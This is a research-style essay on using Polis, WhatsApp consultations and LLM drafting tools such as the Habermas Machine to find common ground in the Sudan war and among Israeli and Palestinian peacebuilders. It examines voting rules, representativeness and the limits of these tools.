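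Civilian opponents of the war in Sudan formed a coalition called Tagadom, or "progress", in October 2023. In *Sudanese Dialogue and Political Processes at a Time of War* (2024), Wanni describes its members as the main political parties, some armed movements, professional groups, civil society organisations and a few of the neighbourhood resistance committees. Build Up reports in *Inclusive Politics* that it provided operational and technical support for the coalition's founding conference. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* reports that Polis and Mersal, Build Up's consultation platform, enabled more than 6,500 people, including members of the diaspora, to help shape the outcomes of the Tagadom process.

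That number shows considerable interest, given the conditions. But it comes from the university's summary of a conference talk by a Build Up staff member. The summary does not specify how many people used each tool, how many were in Sudan or what they agreed on, so nobody can trace any of the coalition's decisions to participants' votes.

The founding conference met in Addis Ababa from 27 to 30 May 2024, and its decisions are public. Radio Dabanga's *Tagadom launches awaited conference to end Sudan war* quotes an organiser as saying that a third of the participants came from outside the alliance. The Christian Science Monitor's *An alternate future for war-torn Sudan* reports that the conference adopted a road map calling for a ceasefire, protection of civilians, aid delivery and the military's return to barracks. The final statement, covered in Sudan Tribune's *Tagadum condemns failure to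 halt war, proposes vision for peace* (2024), condemned both the army and the RSF for abuses, for obstructing aid and for failing to negotiate an end to the war.

Demands like these would do well on any bridging score, and most civilians probably shared them before anyone voted. The coalition found it much harder to agree on how to treat the armed sides. According to Radio Dabanga's *Former Sudan PM Hamdok confirmed as Tagadom president*, some participants wanted to cancel a declaration that Tagadom had signed with the RSF. Darfur24, a Sudanese news site, alleged that many members of one large party had come to promote the RSF's agenda, while another wing of that party opposed the conference and held a rival press conference in Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital.

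Before the conference met, Wanni had raised doubts about who would be heard. The coalition had already begun choosing its roughly 600 invitees when its Western supporters began talking about "digital inclusion", and Wanni could not see how this would help people living in the war zones. On this view, a long list of participants can make a process run by political elites look open. To answer the criticism, Tagadom would have had to show that the public had changed the leaders' position on some point. The number of online participants, 6,500, does not show whether that happened.

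In December 2024 Tagadom's leaders met in Entebbe. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan’s Tagadum coalition refers key issues to political mechanism* (2024) reports that they referred three disputed questions for further study, including whether to challenge the legitimacy of the army-backed government in Port Sudan. Two months later the civilian coalition broke up, despite its members' agreement on a ceasefire and humanitarian aid. Some members joined the RSF in setting up a rival government, while those around Abdalla Hamdok, the former prime minister who had led Tagadom, formed a new alliance that refused to take part.

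### Consultations over WhatsApp in 2025 and 2026

Build Up continued the consultations through Mersal, which runs on a WhatsApp chatbot and has more than 9,000 subscribers. Slachmuijlder's *AI: Hope or Hazard for Peace?* (2025) reports that a steering committee of Sudanese people with varied backgrounds guides it. Participants can record comments in their own dialect, vote on Polis and join longer group discussions on Remesh. WhatsApp works well on slow connections, but using it means the consultation depends on a company's service and on whoever controls the network. International IDEA's *Sudan implements nationwide ban on WhatsApp calls, citing security concerns* (2025) reports that the Sudanese authorities banned WhatsApp voice and video calls in July 2025. The ban did not cover text messages.

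Build Up held rounds with Polis in August and October 2025. Its *Mersal Consultation Report* (2026) covers a later round, which it ran from 25 March to 10 April 2026 in coordination with the offices of the UN and EU envoys for Sudan. Build Up asked people what message they wanted to send to an international conference on Sudan in Berlin. The 1,640 participants, 44% of them inside Sudan, contributed 863 statements and cast more than 61,000 votes.

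An average of 37 votes per person is impressive for volunteers in a country at war, but it covers only about 4% of the 863 statements, and each statement received about 71 votes. If the participants fell into three groups of equal size, a typical statement would have about 24 votes from each group, and the margin of error on a group's agreement would be around 20 percentage points. A statement that appears to have 65% support in every group might therefore have only minority support in one of them. The number of votes varies because the program shows some statements far more often than others, and the average would be higher if moderators removed any statements. Even so, the Uber consultation could measure support for each statement much more precisely because it had only 98 statements, although fewer participants were left in the analysis.

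Build Up acknowledges that the participants were volunteers with mobile access and do not represent the Sudanese population. It asks readers to treat the results as a sign of where people agree and differ. According to International IDEA, the RSF cut El Fasher's internet and telephone networks when it captured the city in October 2025. Nobody there could have taken part in a WhatsApp consultation during the outage.

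### Summaries by language models

Reading 863 statements and their votes takes time, and organisers increasingly use LLMs for this. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) found that the limit on how much text a model could read at once significantly affected the quality of its results. Current models can read all 863 statements at once, since at 20 words each they total about 17,000 words. In a slide presentation on Polis, Wright describes Polis 2.0, a new version in which an LLM writes a narrative report while people are still voting. Later versions are supposed to recommend which statements moderators should remove and help participants write their own.

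A fluent summary can leave out what matters most to a mediator, such as how divided each group is. If 90% of one group and 55% of another support an immediate ceasefire, a summary could accurately state that both groups support one, even though nearly half of the second group does not. Printing each group's votes beside every claim can guard against this. Errors would be harder to catch if one model helped write the statements, chose which to remove and summarised the votes, because people checking the summary would not see what was lost in the earlier steps.

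Build Up says it uses AI to interpret responses and to help find positions that bridge a divide, but it describes no test of the AI's accuracy. No published comparison shows whether mediators make better decisions with an LLM's summary than with the ordinary Polis report.

### When the groups on the map are not the sides in the war

Polis finds the groups that best explain the votes, and these may have little to do with the sides in the conflict. Suppose Sudanese participants disagree about the role of religion in the state and about which armed side is worse, and their views on the two questions are unrelated. If eight statements concern religion and two concern the armed sides, with each topic splitting people evenly, religion will account for 80% of the variation in votes, and the main axis of the map will separate religious from secular participants. If two statements concerned religion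 and eight concerned the armed sides, the main axis would separate supporters of the two armed sides instead.

Organisers can steer the map with their seed statements, even if they mean to be neutral, because the seeds get the earliest votes and later participants read them before writing their own statements. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements are over-represented in the votes and that the method relies on benevolent moderators. Someone acting in bad faith could also steer the map with false accounts.

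A proposal can look much safer than it is when the groups Polis uses don't match the sides in the conflict. For example, Polis might divide people into two religious groups, with RSF supporters making up a tenth of each. If all the RSF supporters reject a proposal and everyone else accepts it, agreement is 90% in both groups and the Polis score is about 0.81. A mediator would see an excellent result, even though supporters of one of the two armies unanimously oppose the proposal.

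Organisers could avoid this by asking participants which side they support and calculating agreement for each side separately. Polis can link votes to such information, but people in a war zone may be in danger if it leaks, and many would refuse to answer or lie. Organisers could more safely include several statements about the war's central issues, such as whether the RSF must disarm before talks begin, and check whether the map separates people on those. This gives the organisers more influence over the map, so they should publish the statements they added and the ones they removed.

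### From a shared statement to the people who are fighting

Even an accurate opinion map with good turnout would have to influence someone who can stop the fighting. The Berlin conference on 15 April 2026 shows how difficult that is. The Mersal consultation was meant to inform the ministers who met there, and a group of Sudanese civilians also prepared a joint call to end the war. EEAS's *Sudan* (2026), a statement by five international organisations, says many of these civilians were at the same table for the first time in three years. In their text, published as AllAfrica's *Joint Call to End the War and Advance a Sudanese-Owned Political Process* (2026), they ask other countries to stop the flow of arms and demand that war criminals face justice. They drafted it in Addis Ababa two days after the online consultation closed, so they could have used its results, but the timing alone does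 not show that they did.

The organisers excluded both armies from the conference, and both objected, according to Amani Africa's *The third international Conference on Sudan opens a new opportunity*. Sudan's foreign ministry accused the organisers of "colonial tutelage". Radio Dabanga's *Germany: €1.5bn aid pledged in Berlin, but no Sudan ceasefire deal* (2026) reports that the conference raised €1.5 billion in aid but produced no ceasefire.

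There are good reasons to keep the armies out of a meeting about civilian politics, and aid on that scale could save many lives. But the demand to stop the flow of arms was addressed to foreign governments, and those supplying the two sides could ignore it. Consultations like Mersal could help a mediator choose ceasefire terms only once the armies were negotiating. Five days after the conference, Chatham House's *After three years of war, Sudan’s civilians need stronger support* (2026) reported no sign that the war was easing.

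## Language models that draft statements for divided groups

A language model can write a new statement from what everyone has said, whereas Polis can only find common ground that a participant has already put into words. The best-known such system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes a group statement meant to express what all members of a divided group can endorse. In British experiments, people preferred its statements to statements written by other participants somewhat more often than not, and groups ended up slightly less divided. The questions concerned British public policy, and the groups were not in violent conflict.

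### From private opinions to a shared text

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and its tests, which involved 5,734 people. Participants worked in groups of about five but never spoke to each other. The researchers compare this to caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each person privately before proposing terms.

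Each participant had five minutes to write an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The system then produced a statement in three steps:

1. One language model read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A second, smaller model predicted from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
3. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner.

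The system ran these steps several times to produce a few winning statements, which participants then ranked themselves. It used the same voting rule to select the group's favourite, and each participant privately wrote a criticism of it. The system then repeated the process using the opinions, the favourite and the criticisms. Participants ranked the revised statements, then chose between the best original and the best revision. Each question took about 15 minutes.

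Both models started as versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The developers trained them on data from 2,473 people discussing 1,630 questions. The writing model learned from statements that participants had rated highly, and the predicting model, called a reward model, learned from their rankings. Someone who ranks X above Y above Z has made three choices: X over Y, X over Z and Y over Z. The reward model gives each statement a score for each person, and training adjusts the scores to fit such choices using the formula

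probability of preferring X to Y = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d</sup>)

where d is X's score minus Y's. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the prediction step, a simulated election, contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that people endorsed. The small trained model also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that had only received instructions. Current models are far stronger, so that gap may have closed, but asking a chatbot for a compromise is still not the same as using the Habermas Machine.

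In a conflict, the reward model would need rankings from people on each side, in their own languages. The 2026 article warns that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or another language. If the model predicted one side's preferences more accurately than the other's, its simulated election would be unfair even though every vote counted equally.

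### How the votes pick a winner

An invented example shows how the voting rule, the Schulze method, works. Fighting has closed a market between two villages. Two people from the larger village and one from the smaller each rank three statements about the market.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger village, person 1 | Reopen now | Reopen with joint guards | Keep it closed |
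| Larger village, person 2 | Reopen now | Reopen with joint guards | Keep it closed |
| Smaller village | Keep it closed | Reopen with joint guards | Reopen now |

The method compares the statements two at a time. "Reopen now" beats each of the others by two votes to one, so it wins. In larger groups the results can form a circle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then measures the strength of each chain of victories by its narrowest victory. A ranks above B if the strongest chain from A to B is stronger than the strongest chain from B to A.

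The developers chose this kind of rule because it keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. If the model wrote ten versions of the joint-guards proposal, counting only first choices could divide its supporters among them. The Schulze method avoids this if everyone treats the versions as equivalent.

But in the example, the smaller village gets the result it likes least, while the joint guards lose even though nobody ranks them last. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues criticise the Habermas Machine's rule for this reason in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026). They imagine a model that writes 100 statements, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it and voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable.

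One proposed safeguard is called the proportional veto core. A set of voters can block a statement if they all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. That share must be greater than 100% minus the voters' share of the group, so 40% of voters must agree that more than 60% of the alternatives are better. In a group of five choosing among four statements, two dissenters could block a statement they both ranked last. One dissenter couldn't block any of them, because three better statements out of four is 75% and the threshold is 80%. With 16 statements, one dissenter could block the three they liked least.

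Chooi and colleagues tested this on artificial data, with ChatGPT supplying both the statements and the voters' preferences. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the researchers' standard. Statements that an LLM wrote to express common ground usually did well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population. The Habermas Machine also tries to express common ground in its candidate statements, so options as one-sided as "reopen now" should rarely reach the vote.

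Even under a proportional veto, a group's power depends on its size, whereas max-min agreement gives weight to a small group that could wreck a settlement. The developers could change the rule without rebuilding the rest of the system. According to the 2026 article, they tried several rules in an earlier version, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant.

### The contest with human writers

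The result that drew the most attention is that people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. These mediators were ordinary participants, whom the article calls "nonprofessional", and none took part as a peace mediator. The researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to write statements. They trained these writers and offered them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's.

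Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This experiment had no round of criticism and revision, so it compared only first drafts. It did not test what a professional might achieve by asking about the reasons for someone's position or by persuading a reluctant person.

The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view.

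Outside judges found the AI's statements less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The evidence on fairness is therefore weaker than suggested by the article's summary, which reports that the judges gave the AI higher ratings for perceived fairness.

A lead of 56 to 44 over amateurs is modest. The AI's larger practical advantage is speed, since it took seconds and the human writers took several minutes. The researchers emphasized speed and scale more than beating human mediators.

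### How far opinions moved

Participants rated their positions before and after the session. The researchers measured group agreement as the percentage of members on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller. A group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60, so one person switching to the larger side adds 40 points. In the three main experiments the score rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one such switch in every five groups.

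In one experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants reported no change in their view after 60.3% of the discussions and a move towards the group's opinion after 30.1%.

In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement. Their agreement did not change, which suggests that reading the other side's views was not enough to increase it. However, the researchers recruited these people separately. These participants also did not write criticisms, so some of the difference could come from the work of improving a draft. The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary conversation, because the participants did not talk to each other.

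Opinions converged to a similar degree when participants had preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's. This finding was exploratory, but it suggests that drafting a shared text matters more than whether an AI writes it. An organisation with a good human drafter might get the same benefit when working with a small group.

The round of criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version in 64–68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Groups still ranked statements from a system that had seen the criticisms above statements from one that had not.

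The team repeated the main experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, in three weekly sessions in 2023. Group agreement rose by a similar amount. Separate groups also tended to shift their views in the same direction on five of nine topics. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions did not change on Brexit, where people had long since taken sides.

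This replication makes it less likely that the results depended on an unusual set of online volunteers. The team that built the system ran all of these experiments, although it registered its analyses in advance and published the data. Most of the later work extends or criticises the method rather than repeating the experiments with new groups of people.

### Minority views in small and large groups

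A tool that reduced division by wearing down the minority would be dangerous in a conflict. In groups that began divided, opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The larger side gained supporters in 29–32% of discussions and the smaller side in 20–26%.

The researchers also estimated how much the minority's opinions influenced each statement. To do this, they converted the opinions and statements into numbers, much as the Yemen project did with words, and placed each one on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average and had 29% of the influence on the first statements. Their influence rose to 36% after the criticisms. These figures are averages, so the minority in a particular group could have had less influence than its share.

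Larger groups may be harder to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested LLM summaries of 1,000 contributions on two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. Every model tested was worse at representing participants who said they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. The summaries were produced without a simulated election or a round of criticism, so this result doesn't contradict the findings for groups of five, but it makes it risky to assume those findings will hold for thousands of people.

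In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that statements for large groups might become short and bland, and that people would struggle to check whether the AI had invented some of the opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine these ten at a time, and then combine the results. People could inspect the text at every stage. But a 10% minority spread evenly would have one member at each table, and if the first statements left out its view, the later stages would have no record of it.

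### Feelings, behaviour and real stakes

The experiments measured agreement on a text and opinions about an issue. In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, objects that they did not measure whether participants came to respect, trust or empathise with each other. They also did not measure hostility between groups or what people did afterwards. The final survey came immediately after the discussions, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

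The choice of questions also limits what a peace mediator can learn from the results. The researchers removed questions that might provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* notes that an earlier version of the project had also excluded questions likely to draw extremist views. This was a reasonable precaution in an experiment with strangers, but a mediator in a war may need answers to exactly the kinds of questions that were excluded.

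The developers, Tessler and colleagues, wrote in 2026 that private mediation lets people speak without worrying what the others will think, and that participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they concede that it does little to build trust or empathy, which may matter most in resolving a conflict. They add that a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice if people do not trust each other.

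The experiments also leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the result had political consequences. Someone who understood the system might misstate their opinion to shift the statement in their favor. Participants in the experiments had little to gain from doing this, but a delegate to peace talks would have a strong reason to try.

They therefore suggest cautious uses. A human facilitator could ask the system for drafts and edit them before showing them to anyone. In negotiations between states, the system might help only in an early phase, with existing methods used for the high-stakes details. A peace mediator could adopt either idea without giving up the private meetings and personal relationships that mediation depends on.

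Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, similarly want AI to make information easier to reach and arguments easier to follow, but think people must still do the slow work of understanding each other. *Agora* (2026) describes a system designed to teach people to find consensus themselves by practising on AI personas based on real people's views. This training is somewhat like the Liberian programme, which taught residents to settle their own disputes, but there is no evidence yet that Agora affects real disputes.

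### Is agreement the right goal?

The system is named after Habermas, whom its developers credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, objects that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as the outcome discussion should be organised to produce. On this reading, people who argue sincerely must assume that they could agree, but a good discussion can still end in disagreement.

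Palomo Hernández adds that the system reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private, while the machine brings them together. He also suspects that research of this kind improves Google's image and weakens demands for regulation. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues more broadly against treating political problems as technical ones. A company's motives are a good reason to want independent tests, though they do not make its data wrong.

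The best reply is in the 2026 article, which defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group statement can therefore read "we agree on X but disagree on Y". This would give the group an agenda for its next meeting without requiring anyone to pretend to agree. The 2024 article makes a similar point, that people may endorse a text because they think the process was fair.

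This answers the objection to what such a tool could do, but only partly answers the objection to how this one works, because the reward model predicts what each person will like. A frank account of a disagreement therefore wins only if people prefer it to a more comfortable text. Tessler and colleagues do not report how often the winning statements mentioned an unresolved dispute.

The philosophical objection has less force for a ceasefire, because the sides need a text they can both sign but don't have to agree on who started the war. The more practical danger is that both sides endorse a sentence because they understand it differently. A mediator could test for this by privately asking each side what the sentence would require it to do on the first day of the ceasefire.

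Other designs are meant to keep disagreements visible. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* contrasts the Habermas Machine with a method that returns several statements. To represent 100 people with five statements, this method finds a statement and treats the 20 people who support it most as satisfied. It then repeats the process with the remaining 80 people until it has five statements. These can show a mediator what different factions want, but the mediator must still find terms the factions could share.

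Zaghouani proposes linking every clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. The system would remove a contribution, rewrite the clause and check whether it changed. Participants could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and people would have to approve the final text. Negotiators might value such a record because they have to explain to their own side where a concession came from. But it could also reveal who first suggested the concession, which might endanger that person. Zaghouani has not yet built or tested the design.

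### When AI representatives do the deliberating

The Habermas Machine needs people to write opinions and read drafts. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents do this for them. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion in the user's name, propose statements and rank those of other agents. The Schulze method combines the rankings to pick a winning statement, which can change whenever an agent joins or a user makes a correction. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

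Agents acting alone tended to write similar opinions. Opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745 on the cosine scale that the Yemen project used, where 1 is the most similar. The average was 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users about the topic, but only 33 opinions came from these interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Longer notes about a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Low and colleagues suspect that the language models' own tendencies were replacing the information the agents had about their users.

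Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one, even though the site sent weekly emails pointing to possible errors. Some of the others may have been satisfied, while others may never have looked at what their agents submitted. In a peace process, this uncertainty would make it hard to know whether apparent public support for a proposal came from people or from their software.

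Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement, using data from ten discussions. Two LLMs rated how well each statement represented the agents and how easily someone could act on it. The site's own method scored highest on representation, but the two LLMs gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practicality. They gave 3.9 and 2.9 to a single model told to be specific.

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how specific a statement is and how well it represents the agents, but their two judges differed on its size. For each agent, the judges decided whether a statement or a plain summary represented the agent better. One judge chose the specific statement in only 26% of its clear verdicts, and the other in 87%. By the second judge's scores, specific statements were only slightly less representative, since the site's own method got 93%.

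If the trade-off is real, it is a serious problem for peace agreements. Everyone can endorse a statement that civilians deserve safety, but a ceasefire has to name who withdraws, from where and by what date. A system that rewards only endorsement may keep producing general statements without those details.

People who delegate deliberation to agents also miss the part of the process that might change their minds. Low and colleagues say their platform cannot yet show whether users' views shift when agents deliberate for them. The British experiments found convergence among people who had read, ranked and criticised the drafts themselves, so this result does not carry over to people whose agents deliberated for them.

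### Looking for terms that both sides could accept

No published study has tested the Habermas Machine with groups in a violent conflict, although Konya and colleagues used LLM drafting with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in 2024. In *Argumentation for Common Ground*, Cavatorta and Rago (2026) apply a different kind of AI to the same conflict. They calculate which combinations of peace terms citizens on both sides might accept, given their reasons for and against each term, instead of asking a model to write prose that people will like.

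The method treats an agreement as a set of clauses. A citizen's reasons strengthen or weaken their view of a clause. A clause the citizen supports counts in favour of every agreement containing it and against every agreement without it. A clause the citizen opposes has the reverse effect. Each agreement's score starts at a neutral 0.5, and a formula moves it towards 0 or 1.

Cavatorta and Rago illustrate this with two clauses, one halting Israeli settlement building and the other giving official Palestinian recognition to Israel. In their example, a hypothetical Israeli wants recognition without the halt, and a hypothetical Palestinian wants the halt without recognition. The method ranks the four possible agreements.

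| Agreement | Israeli's ranking | Palestinian's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | 1 | 4 |
| Settlement halt only | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 |

The two people disagree about both clauses, yet both prefer the full exchange to the status quo. An opinion map built from votes on single statements could miss this, because neither clause has support on both sides. The result depends on how strongly each person feels about each clause. If the Israeli minded the halt more than they valued recognition, they would prefer the status quo to the exchange, and the common ground would disappear.

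Cavatorta and Rago have run preliminary experiments with survey data, some of which an LLM retrieved from published reports. They have not yet shown that negotiators reach better terms with the method. The method also becomes unwieldy as talks grow more detailed, because each added clause doubles the number of possible agreements. Ten clauses give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give more than a million.

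Finding the exchange would not solve the commitment problem either. Palestinian leaders could recognise Israel in a single declaration, while an Israeli government would have to maintain the halt year after year.

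## The 2024 process among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, a group of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used a process that combined digital dialogue, bridging-based ranking and LLM drafting. They agreed almost unanimously on ten statements, including a demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. But everyone involved already worked for peace, and only 71 people voted on all ten statements. The ceasefire that freed the last living hostages came 15 months later, under a US government plan.

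The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of more than 160 civil society organisations at the time, ran the process on Remesh. Relations between its Israeli and Palestinian members had become strained after the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel and the war that followed. Konya and colleagues, who include academics and staff of Remesh and ALLMEP, believe theirs may be the first study of LLMs used to bridge a divide during a high-stakes conflict.

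### Separate dialogues, then a joint one

Each of three sides first held its own dialogue. The organisers treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a separate side because they may not fully identify with either Israelis or other Palestinians. The organisers had Israeli Jews go first, as the more powerful side, because the first group would have to take part without having seen any goodwill from the others. At least 70 Israeli Jews took an active part, followed by at least 28 Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza and then at least 13 Palestinian citizens of Israel. The organisers shared the results with all sides before the joint dialogue in July.

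The first version of the study reported about 120 participants in the joint dialogue. The published version reports at least 138, of whom 109 were Israeli Jews, 17 were Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 12 were Palestinian citizens of Israel. Exact totals are impossible because people took part anonymously. The Paris Peace Forum's project page, *AI Pulse for Peace* (2025), gives a total of 420 peacebuilders, which is possible only if hardly anyone joined more than one stage.

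### From typed answers to a ballot

Each round began with a digital dialogue of the usual kind, including estimates of the missing votes. The organisers then selected promising answers, starting with those that had high max-min agreement across groups defined by characteristics such as age, gender and religiosity. With so many groups, one bad estimate for a small group could exclude a good answer, so they added a second set using the Community Notes model, which separates an answer's general appeal from its slant towards one camp. For this set, they kept answers close to a slant of 0 and an appeal of 2. An answer with no slant and an appeal of 1.5 is 0.5 away from that target, while one with a slant of 1 and the same appeal is √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.1 away.

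GPT-4 listed the distinct ideas in the chosen answers, then wrote a short statement for each, keeping participants' own words where it could. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the process did not use a second model to predict which draft each person would prefer. The organisers tested several versions of the instructions by showing the resulting statements to native speakers of Hebrew and Arabic, without telling them which version had produced which text. The speakers always preferred statements produced from instructions and examples in their own language. For the joint round, GPT-4 wrote every statement in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

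People from each side reviewed the questions before participants saw them, the draft statements before the vote, and the results afterwards. Language experts also compared the drafts with the original answers, and revision continued until the reviewers considered the statements fair. These checks responded to a fear that the other side could secretly tilt the outcome. Google Translate's live translation of participants' answers was the only AI output that nobody checked as it appeared.

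The three language versions still differed after the review. In English and Arabic, the first message to residents of the region is about condemning violence, while in Hebrew it is about rejecting every form of violence. Someone who thinks armed resistance is sometimes legitimate might accept the English or Arabic wording but not the Hebrew, so a high vote for this message may hide a disagreement.

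In the final vote, participants rated every statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements by how much they agreed with them. The organisers counted these votes directly, without AI estimates. Participants could therefore vote down a statement if GPT-4 had distorted a view or the program had overestimated its support. But if a program wrongly rates a proposal as divisive, a vote cannot correct the error, because the proposal never reaches the ballot and neither the reviewers nor the voters learn that they would have agreed on it.

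### Giving each side equal weight

Of the 71 people who voted on all ten statements, 50 were Israeli Jews, 14 were Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and seven were Palestinian citizens of Israel. An ordinary count would have let the Israeli Jews outvote everyone else. The organisers thought it would be wrong to turn people away to even up the numbers, so they adjusted the scoring to correct for the imbalance.

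Max-min agreement does this automatically, since it depends only on the level of agreement in the least supportive side. For the rankings, the organisers used the Dowdall score, which gives a statement one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, a third for each third place and so on. They averaged the scores within each side, then averaged the three results.

Suppose there are only two statements, X and Y, and that 40 of the 50 Israeli Jews rank X first while all 21 Palestinians rank Y first.

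| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli Jews (50) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| West Bank and Gaza (14) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Palestinian citizens of Israel (7) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average over all 71 people | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Average over the three sides | 0.63 | 0.87 |

X wins if each person counts equally, but Y wins if each side counts equally. The organisers also used a version of instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first-place rankings. They again averaged each side's share of first places, so that the larger side had no advantage.

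These measures depend on a political choice about what counts as a side. Counting three sides gives the two Palestinian groups together two-thirds of the weight in the rankings, whereas counting two would give them half. Each Palestinian citizen of Israel also had about seven times as much influence on the averages as each Israeli Jew. Weighting the groups equally is defensible in a process between peoples, but it does not make a small group's figures reliable. Even if the seven Palestinian citizens of Israel had been a random sample of Palestinian peacebuilders in the country, their unanimous support would be compatible with support of only about 60% among all such peacebuilders.

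### Red lines, and the difference between justifying and explaining

In the separate dialogues, people said what they would not accept from the other side and what they would refuse to do themselves. Konya and colleagues took the top three things that Israeli Jews said they would not accept, and the top three from Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, and matched them with things the other side said it would refuse to do.

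| Unacceptable from the other side | Related limit that the other side set for itself |
|---|---|
| Israeli Jews: harming Israeli citizens | Palestinians: supporting or justifying violence |
| Israeli Jews: justifying the October 7 attack | Palestinians: supporting or justifying violence |
| Israeli Jews: calling for Israel's destruction | Palestinians: refusing to recognise the Israeli side |
| Palestinians: calling for forced displacement | Israeli Jews: talking about deporting Palestinians |
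| Palestinians: denying their existence and rights | Israeli Jews: depriving Palestinians of human rights |
| Palestinians: supporting the war and calling the army moral | Israeli Jews: harming Palestinian civilians |

Some of these pairs fit much better than others. The two on displacement are nearly the same. The last pair is weak because an Israeli could sincerely oppose harming civilians and still support the army, which the Palestinians would not accept. The researchers chose the pairs themselves and describe them only as arguably related. They write that the matches helped to restore some trust, but report no measurement of it.

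When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the results of the first dialogue, some objected that the red line against justifying the October 7 attack could also stop people from discussing why it happened. The group decided that participants could explain the attack by describing its causes, but could not justify it by claiming that it was morally right. Participants could then introduce a hard subject by saying that they would not justify something but could offer an explanation. This distinction may be the most reusable result of the whole process, and it came from the group's discussion of the output, not from a program.

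### The ten statements

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to residents of the region. The two versions of the study give different figures for four of them.

| Statement | Addressed to | Lowest agreement on any side (first version) | Lowest agreement on any side (published version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | Leaders | 92% | 92% |
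| Recognise both sides' trauma | Leaders | 90% | 93% |
| International fund to lay the ground for a full solution | Leaders | 93% | 93% |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | Leaders | 94% | 94% |
| Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | Leaders | 93% | 90% |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% | 93% |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% | 92% |
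| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | Residents | 92% | 84% |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | Residents | 96% | 96% |
| Regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% | 92% |

The ceasefire demand was the clear priority, with a Dowdall score of 0.88, while no other demand scored above 0.33. Ranking a demand first gives it one point, and ranking it lower gives it at most half a point, so at least 76% of participants must have ranked the ceasefire first, with the sides weighted equally.

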